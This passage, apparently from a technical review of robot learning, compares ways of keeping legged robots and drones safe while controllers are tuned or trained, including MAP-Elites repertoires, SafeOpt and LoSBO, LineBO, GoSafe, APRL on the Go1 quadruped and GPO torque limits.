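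### Five controllers for a damaged hexapod

The choice of controller affects what a repertoire can contain. At the University of Cape Town, Pouroullis, Blore and colleagues compared five kinds of controller (*Automating Damage Recovery in a Legged Robot*, 2025). They used MAP-Elites to build repertoires for a six-legged robot and then disabled one or two of its legs.

One controller moved the feet along planned paths, much as DyRET's does. Another used linked oscillators to produce a rhythm for each joint. A third used oscillators that restarted whenever a foot touched the ground, which gave it some feedback. The other two were neural networks. One got its weights from HyperNEAT, as QuadraTot's did, and the other from NEAT, an algorithm that stores each weight separately.

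The team also varied the number of cells in each repertoire from 5,000 to 40,000 and rated each repertoire with a score that combines the variety and speed of its gaits. The table gives the best result for each controller.

| Controller | Best score | Cells in that repertoire |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network with separately stored weights (NEAT) | 0.90 | 10,000 |
| Neural network with patterned weights (HyperNEAT) | 0.75 | 5,000 |
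| Oscillators restarted by foot contact | 0.72 | 10,000 |
| Planned foot paths | 0.61 | 10,000 |
| Linked oscillators | 0.19 | 40,000 |

The NEAT network adapted best, with the highest average speed across the damage tests when its repertoire had 10,000 cells. Larger repertoires usually did worse, probably because the same 40 million simulated trials were divided among more gaits, leaving fewer to improve each one.

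Pouroullis and colleagues think NEAT performed better because a robot with missing legs needs an irregular gait, and HyperNEAT's bias toward regular patterns makes such a gait harder to find.

The team ran all the tests in simulation. They used the same simulator to build the repertoires and to test the damaged robot, so the disabled legs were the only reality gap. A network flexible enough to produce an unusual limp may also be flexible enough to exploit a simulator's errors, and the comparison couldn't detect that.

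The team tried to keep dangerous gaits out of the repertoires. A simulated trial ended with a score of zero if the legs collided, the body hit the ground or a leg reached a position where its joints could no longer control the foot properly. The simulator can reject such a gait before any motor has to perform it, but this precaution covers only the dangers that the engineers thought to list.

### How a gait from simulation can still do damage

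A search can exploit errors in a simulator because it selects for high scores, whatever produces them. On ATRIAS, a few settings made the simulated robot take steps lasting less than a tenth of a second. With these settings, the robot didn't fall in simulation and could score well on the task, but Rai and colleagues considered it very likely to fall on hardware. A search that relied on the simulated task score could easily have selected one of them to run on the real robot. The gait score identified many of these settings because the steps didn't look like proper walking.

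Wide searches make this problem worse. Suppose 13,000 gaits would all reach 0.20 m/s on a real robot, and the simulator's predictions have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.05 m/s. The highest predicted speed would be about 0.40 m/s, because the largest of 13,000 random errors is typically almost four standard deviations. With only 64 gaits, it would be about 0.32 m/s. Real errors are less random than this, since similar gaits tend to share them, but a search that compares more gaits is still more likely to pick one that scored well because of an error. This may partly explain why most of the gaits that Lee and colleagues evolved in simulation did poorly on QuadraTot.

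Even a simulator with perfect physics can produce harmful gaits if the score ignores wear. Simulated knees don't crack, so nothing in a search for speed discourages hard landings. In *Learning Agile Soccer Skills for a Bipedal Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), researchers trained a two-legged robot to play one-against-one football, with rewards for scoring and for moving towards the ball, minus a penalty equal to the torque at the knees. They say they added the penalty because gaits with high knee forces, such as those from hitting the ground hard, can damage a physical robot.

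The penalty discourages such gaits without forbidding them. The controller may still land hard if doing so earns enough reward elsewhere, and a goal carried a weight of 1,000 in the total reward. A firm limit on torque would be more reliable, but it might prevent the robot from catching itself when it stumbles. The right weight for the penalty depends on how much force a knee can take, which the engineers have to learn from the real robot.

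Nygaard and colleagues recommend building the physical robot first for a similar reason. In their experience with DyRET, a simulation based on an existing robot gives more realistic results and more sensible gaits. A team that starts with an imaginary robot can easily make choices that are impossible in the real world.

### The case for tuning on hardware

In *A Staged Approach to Evolving Real-world UAV Controllers*, Howard and Elfes (2019) argue that only evolution on the real machine can guarantee real-world performance. They tuned 18 settings of a drone's flight controller without a simulator, and made sure the drone could survive bad trials. Two nylon wires stopped the drone from flipping over, foam covered the floor, and software ended a trial if the drone tilted too far, moved too fast or drew more than 20 amps. An earlier version of the equipment could tune a controller from scratch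 in three to four hours.

The short tether that protected the drone also made the tests differ from free flight, and some controllers that had done well on the tether flew worse without it. The tether had kept the drone within about 20 cm of the floor, so the controllers had experienced only a small range of positions. They had also relied on ground effect, the extra lift that a rotor gets near a surface. The formula that Howard and Elfes cite gives about 7% more thrust for the same power at a height equal to the rotor's radius, and under 2% more at twice that height.

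Howard and Elfes solved this by using the short tether only until the controllers could fly competently, then switching to one that allowed about 60 cm of height. The two-stage search produced controllers that coped with a wider range of conditions and needed fewer generations than the short tether alone. A hovering drone suits this approach because a loose wire can catch it almost anywhere in a small test area. A walking robot covers more ground and puts its full weight on its legs at every step, so a tether can prevent a fall but can't keep that load off its knees and gears.

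## Testing only what is predicted to be safe: a quadrotor tuned by SafeOpt

Howard and Elfes let their drone try bad settings and relied on wires to catch it. A team can also try to predict which settings are safe and test only those. Sui and colleagues' SafeOpt algorithm (2015) does this by adding a safety rule to Bayesian optimisation. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause, 2015) presents the first use of SafeOpt on a real robot, a small four-rotor drone.

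Before each search, the Oslo team had to decide how wide to make DyRET's parameter ranges. With SafeOpt, engineers can allow a wide range and supply one setting they know is safe, and the program searches outwards from that setting.

### A drone with two gains to tune

The drone, a Parrot AR.Drone 2.0, had to move 1 m in one horizontal direction and stop. Its controller calculated how far to tilt:

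u = k₁(x − r) + k₂v

Here x is the drone's position, r the target position, v the speed and u the desired tilt. The gain k₁ sets how strongly the drone reacts to its distance from the target, and k₂ sets how strongly it reacts to its speed. The controller used feedback from an overhead camera system that measured the drone's movement. Separate controllers handled the other directions and the heading.

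The manufacturer's software turned the desired tilt into motor commands. The team had no model of that software, so they lacked the accurate model of the drone that would have let them calculate good gains directly.

Each gain could take 100 values between −0.6 and 0.1, which gives 10,000 possible settings. The team deliberately included positive gains, which were certain to crash the drone. The search started with both gains at −0.4, where the drone flew poorly but stayed stable. Lower gains would have made it unstable.

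Each trial lasted 5 seconds, and the score penalised distance from the target, unwanted movement and large commands. The team counted a setting as safe if its score stayed above a threshold, reasoning that an unstable drone would score far worse over 5 seconds. They set the threshold below the starting controller's score by about 5% of that controller's total penalty. (The printed formula puts the starting controller 5% on the wrong side of the threshold, but the accompanying explanation makes the intention clear.) A threshold equal to the starting score would leave no margin, so the program could never class a neighbouring setting as safe.

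### How SafeOpt chooses a trial

The version of SafeOpt that Berkenkamp and colleagues used works as follows.

1. The engineers supply a setting that they know to be safe, and the robot tries it.
2. For every setting on the grid, the program calculates a predicted score μ and an uncertainty σ. These give a lower bound, μ − βσ, and an upper bound, μ + βσ. The team used β = 2.
3. The program keeps only the settings whose lower bound is at or above the threshold. These form the safe set.
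4. Within the safe set, the program looks for settings that might be the best, meaning that their upper bound is at least as high as the best lower bound. It also looks for settings that might enlarge the safe set, meaning that a score as high as their upper bound would make at least one new setting count as safe.
5. Of all the settings found in step 4, the robot tries the one with the widest gap between its bounds. The program adds the result to its model and returns to step 2.

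Suppose the threshold is 0, the starting setting scores 5 and there is no measurement noise. The model's initial estimate for every setting is 0, with an uncertainty of 5. The table shows what the program would calculate after the first trial if it changed only one gain, using the team's kernel and length scale of 0.05.

| Change in the gain | Predicted score | Lower bound | Upper bound | In the safe set? |
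|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.010 | 4.8 | 1.7 | 7.8 | Yes |
| 0.015 | 4.5 | 0.2 | 8.8 | Yes |
| 0.020 | 4.2 | −1.1 | 9.6 | No |
| 0.050 | 2.4 | −6.3 | 11.2 | No |

The program rejects a change of 0.020 even though the predicted score is well above the threshold, because the true score could plausibly be below it. Of the four settings in the table, it would try the change of 0.015. If the drone scored 7 there, the safe set would reach just over 0.04 from the starting point. If it scored only 3, the safe set would reach about 0.023. The search therefore expands faster when scores are further above the threshold.

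Berkenkamp and colleagues say that ordinary Bayesian optimisation would have started with both gains at 0.1, where the model was most uncertain, and that the drone would have been unstable.

### Thirty trials, none below the threshold

The team ran 30 trials, and no tested setting fell below the threshold. The first three settings were close together, while the program established a small safe region around the starting point. It then took larger steps to find the edges of that region, and finally tested settings near the best one in finer detail. The final controller moved the drone to its target quickly and smoothly. The team published the flight paths but did not report how much performance improved.

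As with DyRET's clean record at low complexity, luck may have helped. If each trial had a 5% chance of using an unsafe setting, all 30 would still be safe about 21% of the time. The comparison with ordinary Bayesian optimisation also favours SafeOpt, because the team chose to include the setting that would have crashed the drone, and they say engineers would normally exclude settings they know to be unsafe. The experiment does show that the safety rule did not prevent SafeOpt from finding a much better controller within a few minutes of flight.

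A threshold on the score protects the robot only from dangers that lower the score. Such a threshold is reasonable for a hovering drone, but a fast gait can score well while it wears out a gearbox. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016), by the same three researchers, gives each safety measure its own model and limit. A team could then require a setting to stay within limits on both motor current and speed.

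### What the guarantee assumes

*Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* also proves that, with a high probability chosen in advance, every setting tested during the search will be safe. The three main assumptions of the proof are that the starting setting is safe, that very large measurement errors are rare, and that the function linking settings to scores has a limited norm, a number that is larger when scores vary more sharply between similar settings.

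The program also needs to know an upper limit on that norm, B, because B determines how wide the bounds must be:

β = B + a term for measurement noise

Without such a limit, the score could drop sharply between two tested settings, and no number of good trials would prove that the next trial was safe.

In practice, teams rarely calculate β. Berkenkamp and colleagues used 2, and others have used 3 or 4. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) point out in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* that choosing β this way removes the guarantee. The drone's 30 safe trials are therefore evidence that the method can work, but the theorem doesn't cover them.

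Calculating β properly could also stop the search. If B were 10 in the example above, β would be at least 10, and the safe set would reach only 0.003 from the starting setting. The drone's grid points were about 0.007 apart, so the program would have had no new setting to try.

### The dispute over the bound

Fiedler and colleagues mainly object that nobody knows how to work out B for a real robot. Engineers may know how heavy a robot is or how fast its motors turn, but no known method turns such knowledge into a limit on the norm. They can't find B by trial and error either, because some of the trials would be unsafe.

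To see how much this matters, Fiedler and colleagues ran SafeOpt on 100 artificial functions whose true norm was 10. They ran each version 10,000 times per function, with 20 trials per run. The last column shows how far the search progressed from the safety threshold towards the best possible score.

| Version | Runs that never got started | Runs with an unsafe trial | Unsafe runs on the worst function | Final performance |
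|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt with β = 2 | 1.9% | 4.0% | 28.6% | 89% |
| SafeOpt with B = 2.5 (too low) | 3.2% | 0.9% | 13.4% | 89% |
| SafeOpt with B = 10 (correct) | 30.4% | 0% | 0% | 82% |
| SafeOpt with B = 20 (too high) | 68.3% | 0% | 0% | 77% |
| LoSBO | 0.02% | 0% | 0% | 91% |

Guessing high is safe but often leaves the search stuck at the start. Guessing low is usually safe too, but it fails often on some functions, and a user can't tell in advance whether their robot is one of those cases.

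A correct B does not ensure safety if other parts of the model are wrong. When Fiedler and colleagues made the length scale four times too long, so that the model underestimated how quickly scores change, roughly a tenth of runs included an unsafe trial. (They report 12.57% overall but 9.43% for the worst function, and these can't both be right.) *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026) cites an autonomous racing project that reported safety violations on hardware caused by wrong model settings.

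Whether a 4% chance of at least one unsafe trial in a whole search is acceptable depends on how much damage a failure would do. It would be a great improvement for ATRIAS, which fell in 187 of 200 random trials, but unacceptable for a machine that a single failure could destroy. Fiedler and colleagues conclude that SafeOpt, as people use it in practice, is cautious but does not guarantee safety. They recommend other algorithms when a crash only wastes a trial, since accepting a few crashes can lead to a better final controller.

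### A limit on slope instead

Their remedy, Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization (LoSBO), replaces B with two numbers that are easier to interpret. One is L, the steepest rate at which the score can change as the settings change, known as a Lipschitz constant. The other is E, the largest possible measurement error. If a trial gives a score of y, then another setting at distance d counts as safe when

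y − E − L × d ≥ threshold

For example, suppose the drone scores 5, the threshold is 0, the error is at most 0.5 and the score can change by at most 100 points per unit of gain. Even in the worst case, the score won't fall below the threshold if the gain changes by no more than (5 - 0.5) / 100 = 0.045.

If L and E are correct, every trial is certain to be safe. LoSBO still uses the statistical model to choose which safe setting to try, but no longer to determine which settings are safe, so a poor model can slow the search without endangering the robot. LoSBO can therefore use β = 2 to guide its search, which probably explains why it performed better in the table than SafeOpt with the correct B.

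The original SafeOpt used both L and B, but Berkenkamp and colleagues removed L because it was one more number for the user to choose. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) criticizes LoSBO on similar grounds, arguing that L is about as hard to estimate as the norm. Stenger and colleagues say that finding L is not trivial, and suggest using a simulator or a sensitivity analysis. In their tests, Fiedler and colleagues calculated L from the artificial functions and added 10%, which nobody could do with an unknown robot. LoSBO's record of no unsafe trials therefore confirms the proof, but doesn't show that a user could choose L correctly.

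LoSBO's assumption is still better, because an engineer can at least reason about how quickly performance could change. It suits a drone's position controller better than a walking robot. For a robot as sensitive to small changes as ATRIAS, L would have to be very large. If L were 1,000 instead of 100 in the example, the largest safe change would be 0.0045, less than one step on the drone's grid.

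Other researchers have tried to estimate the norm during the search, which removes the need to guess B. *PACSBO* (2024) does this from the trials so far, though it still assumes that the chosen kernel suits the robot. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* adds a proof that its own version is safe. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) argues that nobody can currently ensure the safety of SafeOpt-type methods in practice while they rely on a numerical limit on the norm.

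All these methods also need the robot to stay the same. A setting that was safe while DyRET's motors were cool might not be safe an hour later. Stenger and colleagues describe a quadcopter study that combined safe search with a test for such changes, so the program could discard results that no longer applied.

### Why SafeOpt suits simple controllers

SafeOpt calculates bounds for every setting on a grid, which grows exponentially with the number of parameters. With 20 values per parameter, there are 20² = 400 settings for two parameters and 20⁵ = 3.2 million for five. DyRET's 16 parameters would give about 6.6 × 10²⁰. The program has to update the bounds after every trial. To find settings that might enlarge the safe set, it must also calculate how hypothetical results would change the bounds. Fiedler and colleagues consider this impractical for more than three parameters.

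A coarser grid would make the calculation easier but could trap the search at its starting setting. Twenty values across the drone's range would be about 0.037 apart, but the first safe step in the example was at most 0.016, so the search could not reach even the nearest grid point. The figure of 3.2 million is therefore too low for a robot as sensitive as this drone. With the 100 values per gain that Berkenkamp and colleagues used, five gains would give 10 billion settings.

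Hardware studies reflect this difficulty. Stenger and colleagues reviewed 110 studies that used Bayesian optimisation on hardware, with or without a safety rule, and found that most tuned fewer than ten parameters. Versions with a safety rule have worked on drones, motor drives and a legged robot, among others. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) still lists larger controllers and safety during tuning as directions for research.

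### Searching along one line at a time

*Adaptive and Safe Bayesian Optimization in High Dimensions via One-Dimensional Subspaces* (Kirschner, Mutný and colleagues, 2019) introduces LineBO, which avoids the large grid by searching along one straight line at a time. Each line passes through the best setting found so far, often in a random direction. A line with 100 points has 100 settings to check, whether the controller has two parameters or 40. The safe version uses SafeOpt to search each line.

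The team tested LineBO on SwissFEL, a Swiss particle accelerator that produces X-ray pulses, and tuned up to 40 parameters. That is far more than in most robot studies, but the tests give limited evidence about safety. The 40-parameter result comes from a single run. In a separate comparison, the safe version kept the pulse energy above the minimum needed to avoid disrupting the accelerator's users. The main text doesn't say how many parameters were tuned in that comparison. The machine must also limit electron losses, but the system that monitored them was unavailable during the tests.

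An accelerator can also run trials much faster than a walking robot. LineBO beat the operators' previous setting after 600 steps, which took about 15 minutes. At DyRET's 30 seconds per trial, 600 steps would take five hours. *BOIDS* (2024) reports that LineBO is no longer competitive with newer methods for large searches, partly because random directions waste trials. That comparison covers performance, not safety.

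Fiedler and colleagues offer a version of LoSBO that needs no grid. LoSBO's rule defines a safe ball around each tested setting, and a standard optimiser can search inside each ball. They tested this version on mathematical functions with up to ten inputs, not on a robot. As a hardware example, Stenger and colleagues cite a project that used the Lipschitz-based approach to tune a car's steering controller.

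### Better settings out of reach

A search that moves only through safe settings can miss better ones beyond an unsafe range. Suppose a robot walks safely at 0.5 to 0.8 steps per second, falls between 0.8 and 1.2 because its body starts to rock, and walks safely again, and much faster, at 1.2 to 1.4. A search that starts at 0.6 will explore up to about 0.8 and stop. It would have to test unsafe settings to reach the faster gait, because its trials below 0.8 provide too little information to class any setting above 1.2 as safe.

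SafeOpt guarantees only the best setting it can reach safely from its starting point, although Berkenkamp and colleagues call their result a global optimum. Kirschner and colleagues note that no safe search of this type can do better. LineBO can miss even some settings that SafeOpt would find. If the safe region is U-shaped, a straight line from one arm to the other passes through unsafe settings, so LineBO may stay in the first arm while SafeOpt follows the bend to the second.

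Engineers can help by supplying a safe starting setting in each region. For a walking robot, these settings could come from a repertoire of simulated gaits like the one Cully and colleagues used, if someone first checks each gait on the robot. Checking the gaits carries some risk, and engineers can't supply settings for regions that nobody has thought of.

*GoSafe* (2021) lets the robot try settings outside the known safe region. It monitors the robot's state during each trial and switches to a backup controller before the robot reaches a state from which the backup might not save it. If the trial finishes without a switch, the program has found a new safe region and can explore from there. The method has worked on a Furuta pendulum, a rod that swings from the end of a motor-driven arm, and a later version, GoSafeOpt, extends it to systems with more dimensions. The method needs a backup controller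 that can rescue the robot in time, which is probably much easier to provide for a pendulum than for a tall robot that has already begun to tip.

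## Letting the range of movement grow during learning: the Go1 quadruped

SafeOpt widens a robot's options one tested setting at a time, which works for two gains but not for a neural network with thousands of weights. Researchers who train networks on real legged robots usually restrict the network's output instead, keeping each joint close to a standing pose. A narrow limit prevents many falls but also rules out faster gaits. In *Grow Your Limits*, Smith, Cao and Levine (2023) tried a limit that starts narrow and widens as the robot learns.

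They tested it on the Go1, a small four-legged robot made by Unitree. As on DyRET, the extra freedom comes from wider ranges, but here the ranges apply to the commands that the network sends, and they change while the robot is walking.

### How a network learns on the robot

The Go1 has 12 motorised joints, three in each leg. Twenty times a second, the policy (the network that controls the robot) reads the body's lean and speed, the joint angles, the foot contacts and its own last command. It then outputs a target angle for each joint, and a simple controller turns the target into a torque:

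τ = Kp(q* − q) − Kd q̇

Here q* is the target angle, q the current angle and q̇ the joint's turning speed. Kp sets how hard the motor pulls towards the target, and Kd damps the movement.

A separate network, called the critic, estimates how much reward the robot will collect after a given action. Training shifts the policy towards actions with higher estimates. Both networks learn from a stored record of past steps and update between commands. The robot therefore keeps moving while its controller changes, with no separate trials, until it falls or someone has to move it.

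At the start the critic's estimates are worthless, so the policy's commands are close to random. Suppose a reasonable stance allows each joint a third of its full travel. A random command over the full travel puts all 12 targets inside that third with probability (1/3)¹², or about 1 in 530,000. One bad command may do little, because a leg can't move far in a twentieth of a second, but the targets also determine the torques. With the Go1's Kp of 20, a target 0.4 radians (23°) from the current angle produces a torque of 8 newton metres, and one 1.5 radians away produces 30, if the motor can deliver it. Random commands over the full range therefore jerk the legs violently, and most of the data the robot collects comes from falling.

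Smith and colleagues estimate that each fall takes up 5 to 10 seconds, or 100 to 200 steps of learning, in addition to any damage. A robot that fell once a minute would lose 8 to 17% of its time.

### Twenty minutes with a fixed range

The simplest remedy is to fix a narrow action range before learning starts. In *A Walk in the Park*, Smith, Kostrikov and Levine (2022) did this on the A1, another Unitree robot with 12 joints. They kept each target angle within 0.2 radians (11°) of a default pose for one joint of each leg and within 0.4 radians for the other two.

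The A1 began with about a minute of random movement (1,000 steps) and then learned continuously. After five minutes it could inch forwards but was unstable. After ten it took fairly large steps and lost its balance, and after 15 it settled into a more careful walk. The team repeated this four times on foam tiles, and the robot learned to walk within about 20 minutes each time. Single runs on a memory foam mattress, deep bark, grass and a hiking trail took about as long. No run used a simulator for training.

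The position of the range mattered as well as its width. The default pose that had worked in simulation caused more failures on the robot, so the team bent the legs further, moving the middle of the range from 0.7 to 0.9 radians at one joint and from −1.4 to −1.8 at another. Nygaard and colleagues similarly recommended spending the most effort on the default values for DyRET.

Even with a narrow range of movement, the robot could score well by falling. In early tests, the team measured forward speed relative to the robot's own body, and the A1 learned to dive onto its head, because a robot pitching forwards moves quickly in the direction its head points. The team fixed this by measuring speed along the ground.

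*Grow Your Limits* reports that the A1 never exceeded 0.1 m/s. The action range may not have been the cause, because the score was at its maximum for any speed between the target and twice the target, so the robot gained nothing by walking faster. A fair test of the action range needs a score that keeps rising with speed, as in the later Go1 experiments.

### How APRL moves the limit

Smith and colleagues call their method APRL, short for Adaptive Policy ReguLarization. Instead of blocking actions beyond the limit, it makes them unattractive during training. If each target is scaled so that 0 is the standing pose and ±1 are the joint's physical limits, the policy's training maximises the average of

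Q(s, a) − σ × Σ max(0, |aᵢ| − ε)

where Q(s, a) is the critic's estimate for action a in situation s, aᵢ is the target for joint i, and ε is the current limit. The weight σ is 10. A target inside the limit costs nothing.

For example, suppose ε is 0.6 and an action sets one joint to 0.75, another to 0.65 and the rest within the limit. The excesses are 0.15 and 0.05, so the penalty is 10 × 0.20 = 2. Training will favour this action over one within the limit only if the critic's estimate for it is more than 2 higher. The robot can still make a large movement when the expected benefit is large enough, perhaps to avoid falling.

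After every step, the algorithm updates the limit as follows.

1. It raises ε by a small, constant amount, on course to reach the final limit after a set number of steps.
2. A third network, the dynamics model, predicts the robot's next state from its current state and action. The algorithm compares this prediction with what happened.
3. If the squared error reaches a threshold, the algorithm cuts ε by 10% and restarts the climb from there.

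The table shows one cycle with illustrative numbers. The limit starts at 0.2 and rises to 1.0 over 20,000 steps, or about 17 minutes.

| Step | What happens | Limit ε |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Learning starts | 0.20 |
| 10,000 | The limit is halfway through its climb | 0.60 |
| 10,001 | The robot slips, and the prediction error passes the threshold | 0.54 |
| 12,600 | The limit recovers to its earlier value | 0.60 |
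| 30,000 | The limit reaches the full range | 1.00 |

One bad prediction cuts the limit by 10% and also restarts the climb with a full 20,000 steps to go, so in this example the climb finishes 10,000 steps late. Several bad predictions in a row lower the limit much further. If all ten steps in half a second exceeded the threshold, the limit would fall from 0.60 to 0.6 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.21. The published pseudocode sets no minimum for the limit.

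The prediction error measures surprise rather than danger. A familiar kind of fall may barely raise it, while a harmless change of floor could raise it a lot. Slow wear in a gearbox wouldn't show up in it either. Smith and colleagues chose the measure partly because it reveals changes in the surroundings immediately and partly because it favours movements with predictable results. Both properties seem useful for avoiding falls, but neither directly limits the load on the robot.

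APRL also periodically resets the networks to random weights. A network that trains intensively on its earliest data can lose the ability to learn from later data, and resetting the weights restores that ability. APRL keeps the record of past steps, so the new networks can relearn from it quickly. In the pseudocode, a reset also returns the limit to the value from which it last started climbing. This is sensible because a new policy controls the robot badly at first, and the penalty, which only works through training, can't limit the movements of a network that has hardly trained.

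### The Go1 after 80,000 steps

Smith and colleagues trained the Go1 from scratch on flat ground for 80,000 training steps, about 80 minutes, once with APRL and once with the fixed narrow range. The task was to walk as fast as possible without tilting more than 30°. With the fixed range, the robot learned faster at first but levelled off at an average of 0.44 m/s. With APRL it reached 0.62 m/s, about 40% faster, although its speed dropped temporarily when the networks were reset at 40,000 training steps. At 0.62 m/s the robot could take only a few steps before it ran out of floor, which may have limited its speed.

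The team also tried the full range with no penalty, but the robot's movements were too aggressive for them to collect even a small amount of data. This is strong evidence that this robot needed some limit, but it doesn't show how narrow the limit had to be. The hardware tests compared only a narrow range, a growing one and the full one, so a fixed range of intermediate width might also have reached 0.62 m/s.

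With the fixed range, the robot dragged and slid its feet, while with APRL it lifted them and moved in something like a canter. On new ground, without further training, the APRL policy covered a course on grass and another on a slippery 5° ramp about twice as fast as the fixed-range policy, and it crossed a memory foam mattress almost four times as fast. It also fell fewer times overall. A gait learned within a cautious range isn't always safer to use afterwards, because feet that barely leave the floor catch easily on soft or uneven ground.

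When the team locked one thigh joint, the fixed-range policy instead did much better at first, perhaps because a shuffling gait depends less on any one joint. The APRL policy had caught up after 3,000 more training steps, or roughly three minutes. The same amount of practice also made the APRL policy faster on grass and the mattress, but not on the ramp.

The team repeated each of these evaluations at least three times, but they don't report repeating the 80-minute training runs, so the 0.18 m/s gap between single runs could be partly due to luck. The simulated results make that less likely, because speed with the fixed range levelled off at about 0.5 m/s in simulation too.

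### What stopped the falls in simulation

Smith and colleagues used simulation to test versions that would have been impractical to test on the robot. They trained each version five times and tracked its speed, total reward and falls.

| Version | Result in simulation |
|---|---|
| Fixed narrow range | Learned quickly with relatively few falls, then stopped at about 0.5 m/s |
| Full range with no penalty | Fell often, but eventually did far better than the fixed range |
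| APRL | Nearly matched the full range in speed, with significantly fewer falls |
| Constrained learning, with a network that predicts falls | Fell too often early on, because the predictor needed tens of thousands of steps |
| APRL's limit growing but never shrinking | Fell too often for use on hardware |
| APRL's limit enforced by clipping | Fell even more often |
| A penalty for large actions in the reward | Collected high rewards without moving forwards |

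The version without shrinking is the most informative for safety. It started with the same narrow limit as APRL and followed the same schedule, but a cautious start wasn't enough to keep falls down. The robot also needed the limit to tighten when its movements had unexpected results.

Clipping caused more falls than a penalty, even though clipping enforces the limit strictly and a penalty allows exceptions. Smith and colleagues don't explain why, but the way clipping works suggests a reason. If a network outputs 0.9 while the limit is 0.5, the robot receives 0.5, and nothing in training pushes the output back down. As the limit grows, the robot's movements grow with it, whether or not the policy has learned to control them. A penalty keeps the output near the limit, so the output grows only if larger movements prove useful in training. A fixed limit avoids the problem with clipping, which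 may be why simple bounds worked on the A1.

The full range succeeded in this simulation, whereas in *A Walk in the Park* a simulated A1 with no limit made no progress at all. The later experiments used a different robot model, different joint settings and periodic network resets, any of which could explain the difference. Given these conflicting results, an unrestricted policy may not always overtake a restricted one, even with plenty of time.

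APRL's effect on motor strain is less clear than its effect on falls. Smith and colleagues say it leads to lower torques during training, which would follow from smaller changes in the target angles, but they report no torque measurements. They also state that the method doesn't guarantee safety. They aimed for efficient learning and accepted failures that a small robot can survive but a larger one might not. A protective shell helped the Go1 survive them.

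### A growing limit on torque

Growing Policy Optimization (*GPO*; Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026) also starts with small actions and allows larger ones later. Unlike APRL, it trains the robot entirely in simulation, and the team then runs the finished policy on hardware. Falls during learning do no damage, so the growing limit is there to make learning easier, not to protect the robot.

The policy commands joint torques directly. This is harder to learn than commanding angles, because no joint controller holds the legs in place between commands. If the network outputs a torque a, the robot receives

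ã = β tanh(a/β)

Unlike APRL's penalty, the tanh function sets a hard limit by keeping the result between −β and β. Small torques pass through almost unchanged, and large ones level off smoothly near the limit.

The limit follows a Gompertz curve, which rises slowly, speeds up and then levels off:

β(t) = a_limit × exp(−exp(−k(t − t₀)))

For the simulated quadruped, a_limit is 32. With the team's values of k and t₀, the limit starts at 13% of that, or about 4.1. A network output of 10 gives a torque of about 4.0 at the start of training and 9.7 when the limit reaches 32. The limit depends only on time, so it doesn't shrink after an unexpected event.

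Liao and colleagues compared GPO with PPO, a standard training method that keeps each change to the policy small. In simulation, GPO learned faster and followed speed and posture commands more accurately, on both a quadruped and a six-legged robot. The team then tested several policies on a Go2, a newer Unitree quadruped, by pushing it from the side, sending it over muddy and slippery slopes, and pressing down on it as it walked. The table gives success rates over ten attempts. It also includes DeCAP, a method that guides early training with built-in actions that fade away.

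| Method | Side push | Difficult ground | Downward push |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPO | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| PPO | 0% | 20% | 40% |
| DeCAP, torque only | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| DeCAP, with help from position control | 80% | 40% | 70% |

On the side push, the gap between GPO and PPO is too large to be chance. But ten attempts measure how good a finished policy is, not how reliably a training method produces good ones. The PPO policy was also fairly easy to beat because it was very weak: in simulation, the quadruped could not follow a commanded speed under it even in a straight line.

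In tests by Liao and colleagues, a limit that grew in a straight line did worst, which shows that a growing limit isn't enough by itself to improve learning. They attribute the Gompertz curve's better results to its slow start and later acceleration. However, the published settings vary the speed of growth as well as its shape. If time has the same units in every formula, the straight line reaches the full limit at step 3,000, when the Gompertz curve is only at 15%. Slower growth of any shape might have worked just as well.

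### Does the proof explain the benefit?

Liao and colleagues support their method with a proof that a smaller limit makes learning less noisy. Training estimates from random samples how to change the network's weights. The noisier these estimates are, the further the weights wander from a good solution. The proof gives an upper bound on the variance of the estimates:

variance ≤ c × β²

On this account, halving the limit cuts the bound to a quarter, so early training should be steadier.

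The proof assumes that the network's output always stays within half the limit, between −0.5β and 0.5β. In that range, the formula reduces the torque by less than 8%, so if the assumption holds, the policy is already keeping its torques small with little help from the limit. The limit can play a large part in keeping them small only if the outputs often go beyond the range that the proof covers.

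To support the assumption, the team cites joint torques from trained policies, which stay well below half of the full limit. The assumption is easier to satisfy at the full limit than early in training, when the benefit is supposed to arise, because the quadruped's limit is then around 4 and half of it is only 2.

The constant c is a further problem because it depends on how much random variation the policy adds to its actions to explore. If σ is the standard deviation of that variation, c is proportional to 1/σ⁴. A policy has to explore with a small σ to keep its outputs within half of a small limit. If the team halves both β and σ, β² falls to a quarter but c rises 16-fold, so the bound becomes four times larger and the argument supports the opposite conclusion.

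The limit doesn't even appear in the formula for a single estimate:

estimate = (a − μ)/σ² × ∇μ × A

Here μ is the policy's average output, ∇μ is how that average changes with the weights, and A is how much better the result was than expected. The limit can affect learning through A, because it changes what happens to the robot. A simulated robot that stays on its feet probably gives more consistent results than one that keeps falling. This is a plausible explanation for the benefit, but the proof can't establish it because the variability of A is treated as a constant.

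The reward formulas suggest another explanation for the improvement. As printed, they multiply the commanded speeds by β, here a fraction of the full limit, so a command of 1 m/s counts as only 0.13 m/s at the start. They scale the quadruped's commanded body height in the same way, so a 30 cm target would begin at about 4 cm, which the robot could meet by lying down. With no growth, β equals 1 and the robot faces the full task immediately. Starting with an easier task is a well-known way to speed up learning, and it could have produced much of the improvement without any limit on torque. Liao and colleagues could separate the two effects by letting only the torque limit grow in some runs and only the commands in others.

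GPO therefore adds little support to the idea that a growing action range protects a robot while it learns. The hardware results are still valid, whatever caused them.

### Recent learning on physical robots

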